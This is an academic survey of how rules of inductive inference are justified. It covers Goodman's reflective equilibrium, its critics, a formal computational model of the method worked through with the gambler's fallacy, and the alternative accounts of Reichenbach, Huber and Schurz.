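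In *Reflective intuition and the Copi card problem*, Horgan argues that the naive intuition about a probability puzzle gives the correct answer by accident, that further thought gives a wrong answer, and that still more thought gives the correct answer for a good reason. Horgan is optimistic because intuition eventually corrects itself. But a person who stops at the middle stage has reflected and is satisfied with a wrong answer, and Goodman's account includes no rule for when to stop.

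### Justified for the gambler

Another defence accepts that the gambler's rule is justified for the gambler, though not for us, because he can appeal to no higher standard than his own reflection. Stich and Nisbett find this bizarre. They take Goodman to be analysing what people mean when they call a rule justified, and hardly anyone would call the gambler's rule justified, even for him.

Stich and Nisbett's reply uses a method much like Goodman's, since they reject a general account of justification because it clashes with a judgment about a particular case that they won't give up. Their objection counts against Goodman's claim that agreement with accepted inferences is the only justification a rule needs, because the gambler's rule can agree with the inferences he accepts and still, by nearly everyone's judgment, be unjustified. But it doesn't show that philosophers can do without adjusting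 general principles and particular judgments to fit each other.

One could answer that Goodman was talking about the practice of a whole community. If he was defining valid induction, his definition could overrule the gambler, just as a definition of "fish" can overrule someone who still calls a whale a fish. This answer works well for mistakes that other people recognise, but less well for regression to the mean, which most people seem to get wrong. Goodman would have to let their other commitments, such as those to arithmetic, outweigh this mistake.

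### Asking the experts

Stich and Nisbett's own first proposal was that a rule is justified if it agrees with the reflective practice of our society's experts on that kind of inference. Educated people defer to experts about the cause of an air crash or the validity of a theorem, and they usually should. On this account, the three bad rules are unjustified because experts on inference reject them.

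Stich and Nisbett gave up the view that "justified" means "in agreement with the experts' practice" because of an argument they credit to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. It concerns a person they call the cognitive rebel, who says, "I know that the experts reject this principle, but I think it is justified." He may be foolish, but he isn't contradicting himself. If the view were correct, he would be saying that the principle both agrees and disagrees with the experts' practice.

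Stich and Nisbett's final proposal is that someone who calls a rule justified is claiming that it agrees with the reflective practice of whatever people the speaker thinks appropriate. For most speakers these are the recognised experts, but the rebel means himself. A dispute between them is about whose judgment to follow, and Stich and Nisbett compare it to a political dispute, where power, personal style or historical accident may decide the outcome.

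This keeps the rebel from contradicting himself, but it also makes it hard for him to contradict anyone else. If the rebel means that a principle agrees with his own practice, and a statistician who denies that it is justified means that it does not agree with statisticians' practice, they can both be right, even though they seemed to disagree about the principle itself.

Earl Conee and Feldman (1983), in *Stich and Nisbett on Justifying Inference Rules*, replied that the proposal faces much the same objections as the accounts it was meant to replace. Stich later accepted a version of this. If a group of people regarded a charismatic but deranged guru as the expert, they would be correct, on this proposal, to call any wild principle he accepted on reflection justified. This is no better than saying that the gambler's rule is justified for the gambler.

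Carvalho defends expert equilibrium in *Goodman e o equilíbrio reflexivo* by asking what reason the rebel can give for his principle. If the rebel says only that it fits his own practice, the experts can say the same of theirs. If he says his reasons are as good as theirs, he is in effect denying that they are experts. The rebel could still be right, and he may persuade the experts. Until then, Carvalho thinks, the rational course is to accept their consensus, or to suspend judgment if they disagree. He thinks only someone who still wants proof that the experts' rules are reliable would ask for more.

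This is good advice for laymen, but it doesn't show that agreement with experts makes a rule justified. When a rebel persuades the experts, he gives them reasons that were presumably good before the experts changed their minds. Carvalho can reply that the reasons were good because they appealed to other principles the experts already held. That seems right in many cases, and it means that a rule is justified by the experts' whole practice, including conclusions they have not yet drawn from it.

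It is also difficult to say who the experts are. Coppée was a professor and had written a textbook, so he was an expert if credentials are enough. But if expertise requires good reasoning, we need to know what good reasoning is before we can identify the experts. Training alone does not prevent mistakes. Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, describe an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of the people with no background in statistics, 89 percent ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". That ranking must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Among graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business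 school, 85 percent made the same mistake.

In another experiment, researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test should be positive for the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2 percent. Only 18 percent of the participants gave an answer close to this, and 45 percent said 95 percent. These were quick answers, and most participants would presumably correct theirs after seeing the calculation. Expert equilibrium therefore has to mean what experts accept after working a problem through, which is harder to find out than what they say when asked.

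### Cohen's defence of ordinary reasoners

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. He borrowed a distinction from Chomsky's linguistics. A speaker's competence is the set of rules of grammar stored in her mind, and her performance is what she actually says. Slips of the tongue and lapses of memory cause errors in performance, but they don't show that she has the wrong grammar. Cohen's argument, as Stich presents it in his 1985 paper, goes roughly as follows:

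1. A theory of how people ought to reason rests on their intuitions about particular inferences. It is the simplest set of principles that captures most of these intuitions.
2. A psychological theory of people's competence in reasoning has to predict the same intuitions, and it simplifies them in the same way.
3. So the two theories are identical, and normal people's competence cannot be at fault.

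Cohen attributed people's reasoning mistakes to lapses in performance or lack of education. He also thought that experimenters sometimes found fallacies where there were none, because they used the wrong standard or misapplied the right one. The Linda problem may be an example. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter sentence to mean that she is not a feminist, in which case ranking it as less probable is not a mistake.

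Stich replies that the comparison with grammar works against Cohen. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, and neither is the correct one. If people's competence in reasoning also varies, Cohen's method will produce several theories of how people ought to reason and no way to choose between them. Calling each one right for the people who have it would again make the gambler's reasoning justified. Choosing the majority's theory would probably make it correct to ignore regression to the mean. Cohen suggested that this competence may be innate and therefore the same in everyone, but that is a question for psychologists, and Cohen takes the answer for granted.

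Stich also rejects an argument, which he finds in the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, that evolution must have made human reasoning sound. Experimenters gave rats food with an unusual taste and then made them ill with radiation. After one such experience, the rats avoided that taste, even if the illness came hours after the meal. Most illnesses that rats get in the wild probably don't come from food, so the inference from illness to bad food may usually be wrong. But skipping a harmless food does a rat little harm, and eating poison twice can kill it. Natural selection can therefore favour a way of forming beliefs that is usually mistaken.

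Thagard and Nisbett list five policies on when to call people irrational, from not assuming in advance that they are to never interpreting them that way. The middle policy is to call people irrational only if we have an account, backed by evidence, of what they are doing when they break a standard. We seem to have such an account for the treatment table, since the subjects explained which figures they had used. For the Linda problem, whether we have one depends on how the subjects understood the sentences.

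The Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard also asked how psychologists' findings could properly lead logicians to revise their principles. In *From the Descriptive to the Normative in Psychology and Logic* (1982), he considers two models, the historical study of science and the wider form of reflective equilibrium used in ethics, and finds both inadequate. He proposes criteria for comparing whole systems of inference. A system that did better by these criteria could replace one that fitted people's practice equally well, so fit would no longer be the only justification.

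### Different people, different equilibria

Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, argues that the objection does not depend on the experiments. If being justified simply is being in reflective equilibrium, any rule that reached equilibrium for someone would be justified, however strange it was. A group could surely accept the gambler's fallacy after full reflection, whether or not anyone has. Including people's background theories in the equilibrium does not help, since many people are deeply attached to outlandish ones. A community of experts could also end up with absurd rules under the influence of ideology or drugs.

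One counterexample, even a merely possible one, is enough to refute the claim that justification consists in a rule's agreement with accepted judgments. It does much less against the weaker claim that such agreement is good evidence that a rule is justified, because good evidence can sometimes mislead. Stich distinguishes the two claims and thinks Goodman meant the stronger one. Goodman's words support this reading, since the weaker claim leaves open what justification is.

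Stich then raises a more general problem. Suppose people in different cultures learn to reason in different ways, as they learn different languages. We would want to know whether our way is any good. Many philosophers would answer by analysing our concept of justification and checking whether our reasoning satisfies it. But people may learn that concept from their culture too. Stich cites a study by Barry Hallen and J. Olubi Sodipo, who report that the word usually translated as "knowledge" in the language of the Yoruba of West Africa covers only what a person has witnessed, which excludes most of what English speakers call scientific knowledge. If another culture's reasoning fits its standards as well as ours fits our own, this fit does not help anyone choose between the two ways of reasoning. Stich thinks only a person who values inherited standards for their own sake should care about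 such fit.

Stich suggests judging ways of reasoning by things that people in many cultures value, such as happiness, or power to predict and control nature. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he developed this view and argued that people who thought about it would not value true beliefs for their own sake. Whether a belief is true depends on what it is about, and there are many possible schemes for matching states of the brain with states of the world. A belief about "water" concerns only H₂O under one scheme and any liquid that looks and behaves like water under another. Our intuitions favour some schemes over others, but Stich sees no reason to care whether our beliefs are true by the scheme we happen to have inherited.

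Stich's argument works against anyone who thinks that our standards have authority because they are ours. Goodman may have thought this, or he may have thought only that people have nowhere else to start. Stich's alternative also has to start there. We can find out which way of reasoning will give people more power over nature only by looking at how each has done and inferring how it will do. The gambler and the statistician could look at the same casino records and draw different conclusions about the next spin, so they would need to agree on some inductions before Stich's test could settle their disagreement. Real gamblers and statisticians usually do agree on a great many, so the statistician has a good chance of changing the gambler's mind. Neither Goodman's method nor Stich's would give us much to say to a community that shared almost none of our inductions.

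## Wider versions of the method and an exact model of it

Later philosophers, most of them working on ethics, filled in and changed what Goodman had left open about mutual adjustment. The American philosopher John Rawls had described a similar procedure in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" in 1951, two years before Goodman's lectures. According to Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, it was essentially the method Rawls named "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. In a footnote in that book, Rawls notes that the process is also used outside moral philosophy and refers readers to Goodman's pages on rules of inference.

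### Rawls's considered judgments

Goodman started from the inferences people accept, whoever they are and whatever state they are in. Rawls wanted to start only from considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people make these when they are able to decide correctly, are well placed to do so, and want to. For example, they should be reasonably well informed, and should not be frightened or upset or stand to gain from the answer. Rawls also set aside hesitant judgments. In 1951 he had required that people not reach considered judgments by consciously applying a principle, but he later dropped this condition, according to the seminar notes *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007).

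These conditions would exclude a gambler who has just lost his wages and feels sure that his number must come up, but probably not Coppée, who endorsed the gambler's fallacy in a logic textbook. He was presumably calm and had nothing to gain from the mistake.

The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to discard a judgment before reflection has started. Discarding it can also leave a mistake uncorrected. Suppose someone is sure that tails is due after a run of heads, but faintly suspects that earlier tosses don't affect the next one. Rawls's condition would remove the suspicion, the one judgment that might have corrected her.

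### Background theories

Rawls distinguished two kinds of equilibrium, which he later called narrow and wide. In a narrow equilibrium, a person has found principles that match her initial judgments, after smoothing out a few irregularities. In a wide one, she has also considered rival principles and the arguments for them, and may have changed her mind completely. Ideally she would consider every plausible rival and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this and compared his own theory of justice with only a few familiar alternatives.

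The American philosopher Norman Daniels worked out the wide version in 1979. On his account, judgments and principles must agree with each other and with background theories, which supply the arguments for and against rival principles. In ethics, these might be theories of what persons are or how societies work.

The gambler's fallacy shows what the wide version adds. Suppose a gambler expects red after a run of blacks and tails after a run of heads, and accepts the general rule behind both expectations. His rule fits his judgments, so he is in narrow equilibrium and has no reason to change anything. In the wide version, he also has to compare his rule with the view that past results make no difference, and to consider his other relevant beliefs. He probably thinks that where the ball stops depends on its speed, the wheel's speed, and friction, and that the wheel keeps no trace of earlier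 spins. Together with probability theory, these beliefs imply that red is no more likely after ten blacks than at any other time. He has to give up either his rule or some of his beliefs about wheels, and much else that he knows about moving objects supports those beliefs.

Probability theory alone is not enough to correct the gambler. It is a theorem that if the spins are independent, a run of blacks leaves the chance of red unchanged. But whether a real wheel's spins are independent depends on the wheel, and people learn about wheels by induction. The wide version therefore relies on other inductions to correct one of the gambler's.

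Daniels added the condition that background theories must have some support independent of the judgments they are supposed to support. Otherwise they would merely repeat those judgments. If the gambler defends his rule with a theory that luck evens out, and his only evidence for the theory is that red always seems due after a run of blacks, the theory gives the rule no further support. Daniels compared this to science, where agreement with a wider theory helps to distinguish laws from accidental generalizations. Some critics think the condition is unnecessary, because anyone who considers enough cases will discover which generalizations are accidental. But more cases will not help the gambler if he judges each one by the same mistaken rule.

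The wide version can rule out the fallacy only for someone whose other beliefs count against it. As Stich objected, people can be just as attached to outlandish background theories as to bad rules.

### Elgin and the credibility of starting points

The American philosopher Catherine Elgin, who co-wrote a book with Goodman, developed the method into a general account of justification in *Considered Judgment* (1996) and *True Enough* (2017). She calls the commitments people start with "initially tenable". People should not give these up without a reason, but any of them may turn out to be wrong.

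Elgin thinks agreement is not enough, because people can make their beliefs agree by ignoring whatever does not fit. She therefore requires at least some of the commitments that survive to have had some claim to acceptance independently of the others. She also changes the aim of reflective equilibrium to understanding, which a theory can provide without being strictly true. For instance, physicists understand how gases behave partly through the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they had no size.

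Elgin's starting points are meant to answer the objection that agreement among unsupported beliefs supports nothing. An example shows why they are needed. Suppose a detective has ten equally likely suspects, and three witnesses independently name Smith. If the witnesses are only guessing, Smith's guilt is still 10 percent likely. Now suppose that each witness names the culprit 20 percent of the time, and is otherwise equally likely to name any of the other nine. One report then makes Smith's guilt 20 percent likely, two make it 36 percent likely, and three make it 56 percent likely. Agreement can thus turn several weak reasons into a fairly strong one, but only if the reports are each some evidence on their own. Goodman had accepted in 1952 that coherence can only increase credibility that some statements already have.

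The comparison is less favourable when all the judgments belong to one person, because the calculation assumes that the witnesses did not influence each other. The gambler's judgments about wheels and about coins probably come from the same mistaken idea, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of two strangers.

Harvey Siegel rejected this kind of justification altogether in his 1992 paper "Justification by Balance". Like Richard Brandt in 1979, he accused defenders of the method of confusing credence with credibility. Accepting a claim shows at most that a person finds it credible. If the claim does not deserve to be accepted, balancing it against other claims the person accepts will not justify it.

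Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, reply that commitment and credibility usually go together, because people tend to rely on what they find credible and normal people are reasonably good at judging what is. They add that only some commitments in the final state need independent credibility, and that people can discard those that lack it along the way, using theories about when perception, memory or intuition can be trusted. They admit that this assumes people can judge credibility to some degree, but they think everyone except a sceptic has to assume it.

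This reply is a fair answer to someone who doubts the method but trusts ordinary judgment. It is weaker for rules of induction, because normal people are bad at judging some of them, such as the rule that ignores regression to the mean. The reply also gives up part of what Goodman claimed, because if the result depends on starting points that deserve some credit independently of the agreement, the agreement is not the only justification needed.

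### Prejudices and absurd conclusions

Brandt complained in 1985 that the method seemed to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved from the narrow version to the wide one to head off such complaints.

Beisbart and Brun add that pressure to revise comes from theoretical virtues as well as from background theories. A person wants her theory to have virtues such as simplicity, accuracy and wide scope, and may have to give up judgments that she could have kept if only consistency mattered. There has to be some limit on this, or she could pick any theory she liked and adopt whatever follows from it. Beisbart and Brun require only that she not change the subject, as she would if her theory of promises implied that promises never bind anyone, and not that she change as little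 as possible.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that someone could carry out the method perfectly and still end up with absurd views. They imagined a person with the considered judgment that people ought occasionally to kill at random. If that judgment is firm enough and fits his other views, he could keep it in equilibrium. Kelly and McGrath concluded that the method has to start from judgments that people are justified in holding. But then something other than the method has to justify those judgments, and most of the interesting questions about justification have to be answered before anyone applies the method.

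Many defenders reject this restriction because they think we can find out which judgments are justified only by using the method. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method can lead to reasonable commitments without strict filtering at the start, and that it is more plausible if it drops even Rawls's weaker conditions. Beisbart and Brun think the objection expects too much, because justification does not guarantee truth and one person can be justified in believing something that others know to be false. Some starting points may also be so bad that the person never reaches an equilibrium.

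Someone who has been badly misinformed can reasonably hold false beliefs. But the reply does not quite answer Kelly and McGrath's case, because nobody has misled the man who thinks he should kill at random. Calling his view justified for him is much like calling the gambler's rule justified for the gambler, which Stich and Nisbett found bizarre.

### What a defensible version costs

Beisbart and Brun consider eight objections in all, and try to find a single version of the method that withstands every one. They worry that defenders have answered each objection with a slightly different version. Theirs has four conditions:

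- The person's commitments, her theory and her background theories fit together.
- The theory serves her aims in inquiry, which include virtues such as simplicity and scope.
- Her final commitments respect the ones she started with.
- Some of the final commitments are credible independently of their fit with the others.

The conditions rule out the view that coherence alone justifies beliefs. They also don't mention intuitions, since people can start from perception, memory or a theory they already hold.

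Like Elgin, Beisbart and Brun give up the claim that the justification their version of the method provides must lead towards truth, and tie it to understanding instead. They treat equilibrium as an ideal that real people can only approach. They accept that two people, or one person who takes the steps in a different order, may reach incompatible results and be equally justified. They also assume, but do not show, that fit and theoretical virtues can raise modest credibility to the level that justification requires.

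Giving up the link with truth seems worse for a rule of induction than for a theory of justice, because people use rules of induction to form expectations and want those expectations to be right. Beisbart and Brun count accuracy among the virtues of a theory, but a person may have to give up some accuracy for simplicity or scope. Someone deciding whether to bet on red would want a reason to think that the better rule will also give him more accurate expectations.

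### The method as a calculation

Critics have also complained that the method is too vague to assess and amounts to adopting whatever seems best after considering everything. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) answered these complaints in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* with a formal model that a computer can run.

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences on some topic, together with their negations, and a fixed set of valid inferences between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She never accepts a sentence and its own negation, but her commitments may contradict each other in less obvious ways. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences, called its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves.

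Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.

- **Account** is 1 − (a/N)², where a is a total of penalties for mismatch. Every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1. Every consequence of the theory on which the person has no view adds 0.3.
- **Systematicity** is 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², where k is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with no principles gets 0.
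- **Faithfulness** is 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or now denies. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum of account, systematicity and faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues weight these at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1 respectively in their examples.

The person starts with her initial commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest score. She then keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that give the highest score, and alternates between the two steps until neither changes anything. If several choices tie for the highest score, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. She is in full reflective equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and her commitments are exactly the content of her theory.

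### The gambler's fallacy in four sentences

A small example, using the same weights, shows how the steps work. The list has four sentences:

- **Independence:** Earlier results never change the chances on a fair wheel or coin.
- **Due:** On a fair wheel or coin, an outcome becomes more likely if it has not come up for a while.
- **Wheel:** After ten blacks in a row on a fair wheel, red is no more likely than before.
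- **Coin:** After ten heads in a row with a fair coin, tails is no more likely than before.

Independence implies Wheel and Coin, and Due implies that both are false, so Independence and Due contradict each other. Suppose a woman judges both cases correctly but also believes the general rule that outcomes become due. Her initial commitments are Wheel, Coin and Due.

In the first step she chooses a theory. If she chooses Independence, it contradicts one of her commitments, which costs 1, and it implies itself, on which she has no view yet, which costs 0.3. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. Faithfulness is 1 for every theory at this stage, because she has not changed any commitments. Some of her options are:

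| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.894 | 1 | 0.963 |
| Wheel and Coin as two principles | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.917 |
| Due | 0.669 | 1 | 0.884 |

She chooses Independence, since no other theory scores higher. In the second step she keeps this theory and reconsiders her commitments. If she accepts Independence but keeps Due, the score is 0.978. If she rejects Due as well, account rises to 1 and faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)², or 0.938, for a score of 0.994, so she rejects it. Neither step then changes anything, and she is in full equilibrium.

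This is the kind of improvement Goodman had in mind, but it depends on the weights. With Independence as her theory, she gives up Due only if account has more weight than faithfulness. If faithfulness had more weight, she would keep a commitment that contradicts her theory. Beisbart and colleagues likewise think that nobody can settle the charge of conservatism without saying how much the starting commitments should count.

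A man in the reverse position accepts Independence as a general principle but thinks that red is due after ten blacks and tails after ten heads. He chooses Due as his theory, gives up Independence, and also ends in full equilibrium with her score of 0.994. A gambler who starts with only the two mistaken judgments adopts Due without giving up anything and reaches the maximum score of 1.

So nothing in the narrow version favours the correct rule. Beisbart and colleagues suggest representing the wide version by adding a fixed background theory that neither the commitments nor the theory may contradict. If that background theory includes what people know about wheels and coins, nobody can end up with Due, but the person running the model has to put that knowledge in.

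The model treats "grue" in much the same way. Suppose the list contains three reports that an emerald examined before t is green, the sentences "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue", and the prediction that the first emerald examined after t will be green. If someone starts with just the three reports, both generalisations score 0.992, more than any other theory, and she has to pick between them at random. If she also starts out expecting the next emerald to be green, she will choose "All emeralds are green", but only because of that expectation. Beisbart and colleagues mention that one could exclude predicates like "grue" from the list, but we would already need to know which predicates those are, which is what Goodman was asking.

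### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the alternating steps never lower the score and always end. The steps do not always lead to the best possible result, because a person who changes only her theory or only her commitments at each step can get stuck at a position that she could improve by changing both at once.

To see how often this happens, they ran 500 simulations with random initial commitments on one list of seven sentences. In 95 percent of them the final position had the highest possible score, and 75 percent of those were full equilibria. In another 500, they used four fixed sets of initial commitments and varied the weights at random, and the figures were 88 percent and 65 percent. These are good results for the procedure, but they do not show whether people who start from different views will come to agree.

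Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe a larger study that used the model to investigate this. It covered 13,000 randomly generated sets of inferences, with two random sets of initial commitments for each, giving 26,000 starting points. About 52 percent of these led to at least one full equilibrium. Of those that did, 77 percent led to only one, however the random choices went. But when both starting points for a set of inferences led to a single full equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only 27 percent of cases.

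So one person will usually reach one result, but two people who start from different views usually will not reach the same one. Still, the final positions were incompatible much less often than the initial ones, and far fewer positions could be an equilibrium than could be a starting point. This counts against the charge that the method can justify anything. It is less help to someone who wants to correct the gambler, since the mistaken rule in the example above can be an equilibrium.

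The people in these simulations never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though every member was certain to reach one. In later work, which Brun and colleagues also describe, they let people see how others had classified the same examples. Groups with more connections between people were more likely to settle on the same principle. We would expect the same of real communities, but people who influence each other can also converge on a mistake.

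In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) studied when citizens with different moral outlooks would arrive at a shared conception of justice. He used a version of the 2021 model in which people change their views a little at a time, because they cannot survey every possible theory. According to Brun and colleagues, he found agreement more likely when more of the outlooks implied the conception, so it depended on how the views were logically related as well as on the procedure.

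The most thorough test so far is in Freivogel and Cacean's technical report *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024). They compared the original model with three variants, but the results depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences that they could not draw general conclusions about which version performs best. The percentages above therefore hold for particular settings, and we cannot assume they would be similar for a real subject with hundreds of relevant judgments.

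Freivogel and Cacean also look for a better measure of systematicity. One weakness of the original measure is that it gives any theory with a single principle the full mark of 1, however little follows from it. If the woman who started with Wheel, Coin and Due had kept only Wheel and its consequence that Due is false, she would have no view about coins and no general rule. Her position would still score 0.975 overall, compared with 0.994 for the position that includes Independence and explains both cases.

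## Other ways to justify inductive rules

Goodman thought rules of induction need no justification beyond their agreement with accepted inferences. Other philosophers have looked for a justification that would also hold for people who accept different inferences. In the 1930s the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued only that induction will succeed if any method can, having given up trying to show that it will succeed.

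### Reichenbach's net

Reichenbach compared someone who uses induction to a fisherman who goes to sea without knowing whether he will find any fish. The fisherman should take his net, since he may catch something with it and loses nothing by carrying it.

What Reichenbach hoped to catch was the limit of a relative frequency, the value that a proportion settles down to as a sequence of events goes on without end. His "straight rule" uses the proportion observed so far as the estimate of the limit. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the estimate is 60 percent. He argued for the rule as follows:

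1. Either the proportion of heads has a limit or it does not.
2. If it does, then by the definition of a limit the observed proportion will eventually come as close to it as we like and stay that close. The straight rule's estimates will do the same.
3. If it does not, there is nothing to find, and every rule will fail.
4. So if any rule finds the limit, the straight rule does.

The argument doesn't assume that nature is uniform, so someone persuaded by Hume can accept it. But it works equally well for other rules. Suppose someone always adds five to the number of heads before working out the proportion. If 60 percent of the tosses keep landing heads, her estimate is 65 percent after 100 tosses, 60.5 percent after 1,000 and 60.05 percent after 10,000, so it approaches the same limit. Any other number could replace the five, so there are infinitely many such rules. Adding 40 gives an estimate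 of 100 percent after the first 100 tosses.

The argument also sets no limit on how long the search will take. A coin that has landed heads a million times could land tails ever after, and the straight rule's estimate after those million tosses would then be as wrong as it could be. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz writes in his overview *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) that Reichenbach also wanted to justify predictions of particular events, where his argument fails because we cannot rule out in advance that a clairvoyant could predict every toss of a fair coin, while someone using induction would get only half of them right.

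The straight rule applies equally to "green" and "grue". Suppose the first thousand emeralds are green and t falls just after the thousandth. The rule then gives a long-run estimate of 100 percent for both green and grue emeralds, but these estimates cannot both be right if the sequence continues. If later emeralds are also green, the proportion of grue ones drops to 10 percent after 10,000 emeralds and 1 percent after 100,000. The rule therefore corrects its estimate eventually, but before t it gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

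### Huber's two ends

Huber accepts that many rules share the straight rule's advantage but denies that this is a fault. He judges a rule by whether it serves some end, and several rules can serve the same end equally well. Logicians can set out textbook logic with different sets of rules that allow exactly the same inferences, and nobody thinks this counts against any of the sets. So someone who wants to find limits should follow one of the rules that find them. Huber doesn't claim that these rules are equally good for other ends, such as predicting the next event. His view fairly states what Reichenbach proved, but most people use induction to learn about the next event.

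Huber proves a similar result for generalisations. His rule lets us infer "All F are G" as long as it holds for every object we know enough about to check. He assumes that our information about particular objects is true, that we never forget it, and that we will eventually receive all of it. If the generalisation is false, we will eventually find a counterexample, and from then on the rule will not let us infer it. If it is true, we will never find one. So for every generalisation of this form, there is a time after which the rule always gives the right answer, although we may not know when that time has come.

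Huber's proof is deductive, so he also has to justify deduction. Haack thought an inductive argument could show only that valid arguments usually lead from truth to truth. Huber replies that we know of no inference that follows the rules of textbook logic and leads from true premises to a false conclusion. His inductive rule lets us conclude that no such inference exists, and so that valid arguments always lead from truth to truth. The rule does not show that such an inference is impossible, and he concedes that induction cannot establish its impossibility without presupposing it.

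Huber uses deduction to justify induction and induction to justify deduction. This may look circular, but he answers that the two arguments concern different ends. We learn nothing if Ingrid and Desmond each say only that the other is always right, but we can learn something if each vouches for a different quality in the other. Huber doesn't claim to have justified induction and deduction together, so his arguments give no starting point to someone who doubts both.

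He also thinks that the agreement Goodman describes does not exist, even for deduction. From "Athens is the capital of Greece", textbook logic lets us infer "Athens is the capital of Greece or the moon is made of cheese". Many people do not accept this inference, yet few have tried to amend the rule. Instead, the philosopher Paul Grice and others have proposed theories to explain the mismatch. According to Grice, people expect a speaker to be informative and relevant as well as truthful, and the longer sentence is less informative than the shorter one.

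Goodman could reply that this is an example of mutual adjustment. Someone who learns of Grice's theory can accept that the inference is valid and still find it an odd thing to say. The reply seems right, but it relies on a theory of conversation, so it fits the wide version of the method better than Goodman's own brief account.

Huber also objects that Goodman's rule of entrenchment derives what people ought to project from what they do project. Goodman could reply that he was only defining a distinction people already make. But that would not explain why anyone should care about making the projections it counts as right. An end such as finding the truth would explain this.

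Huber's paper doesn't discuss "grue", but his rule applies to any predicate, so before t it allows both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue". The theorem still holds, because anyone following the rule will eventually drop whichever generalisation is false. The inductive argument for deduction has a grue-like rival too, since every valid inference checked so far also fits the claim that valid inferences preserve truth if checked before t and fail otherwise.

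### Following the best predictors

Schurz thinks Reichenbach applied a good idea at the wrong level. No rule for predicting events can be best in every possible world, but perhaps a rule for using other people's predictions can at least keep up with the best of them. He calls this meta-induction, and describes it with a prediction game:

1. In each round an event occurs, which the players record as a number from 0 to 1. For example, rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0.
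2. Before the event, every method in a fixed, finite group gives its prediction, also as a number from 0 to 1. The methods may be formulas, human experts or self-proclaimed clairvoyants.
3. A method scores 1 minus the distance between its prediction and the outcome. Its success rate is its average score.

The meta-inductivist sees the other methods' past scores and current predictions before making her own. She could copy the method with the best record, but some methods may get worse when people copy them. For example, a forecast that a share will rise can lead so many investors to buy it that the price crashes. In one of Schurz's simulations, four methods predicted wrongly whenever someone copied them. A cautious copier's success rate fell to zero, while the four methods averaged 75 percent.

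The solution is to take a weighted average of all the predictions. If m methods have played n rounds, and a method's total score is S, its weight is

e^(ηS), where η = √(8 ln m ÷ (n + 1))

and ln is the natural logarithm. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are two methods, which have scored 60 and 50 points in 99 rounds. Then η is about 0.235, and the better method has about 10.5 times the weight of the other, or 91 percent of the total. If it gives rain a probability of 0.8 and the other gives 0.3, the meta-inductivist predicts about 0.76.

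A theorem from machine learning limits how far she can fall behind. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, states it as

best method's success rate − meta-inductivist's success rate ≤ 1.77 × √(ln m ÷ n)

For ten methods over 1,000 rounds, ln 10 is 2.303, so the square root is 0.048 and the limit is 0.085 a round. If the best method has scored 900 points, she has at least 815. (*The Impact of Meta-Induction* gives 0.0023 for this example because it leaves out the square root.) A slightly more exact version of the formula reduces the largest possible gap from 85 points to 68. After 100,000 rounds the limit is only 0.0085 a round, but after ten rounds it is 0.85, which guarantees almost nothing. In practice the gap is usually much smaller than the limit, and Schurz reports that it averages about 5 percent of the worst case in realistic tests.

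The theorem holds whatever the events are, even if someone chooses them to make the meta-inductivist fail. It requires that predictions can be averaged, and that the loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average loss of the predictions in it. Schurz has extended the result to games without some of these restrictions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the meta-inductivist will do well, because if all the available methods are bad, hers may be bad too.

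### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

So far this justifies only a way of combining predictions. Schurz justifies ordinary induction by experience: methods that extend observed patterns have done better up to now than clairvoyance or guessing, so meta-induction favours them. He argues that this avoids Hume's circle, because the past record is observed and the theorem justifies meta-induction without assuming that the future will resemble the past. If clairvoyants began to do better, the meta-inductivist would switch to them. Experience must also settle which inductive method is best for a given subject.

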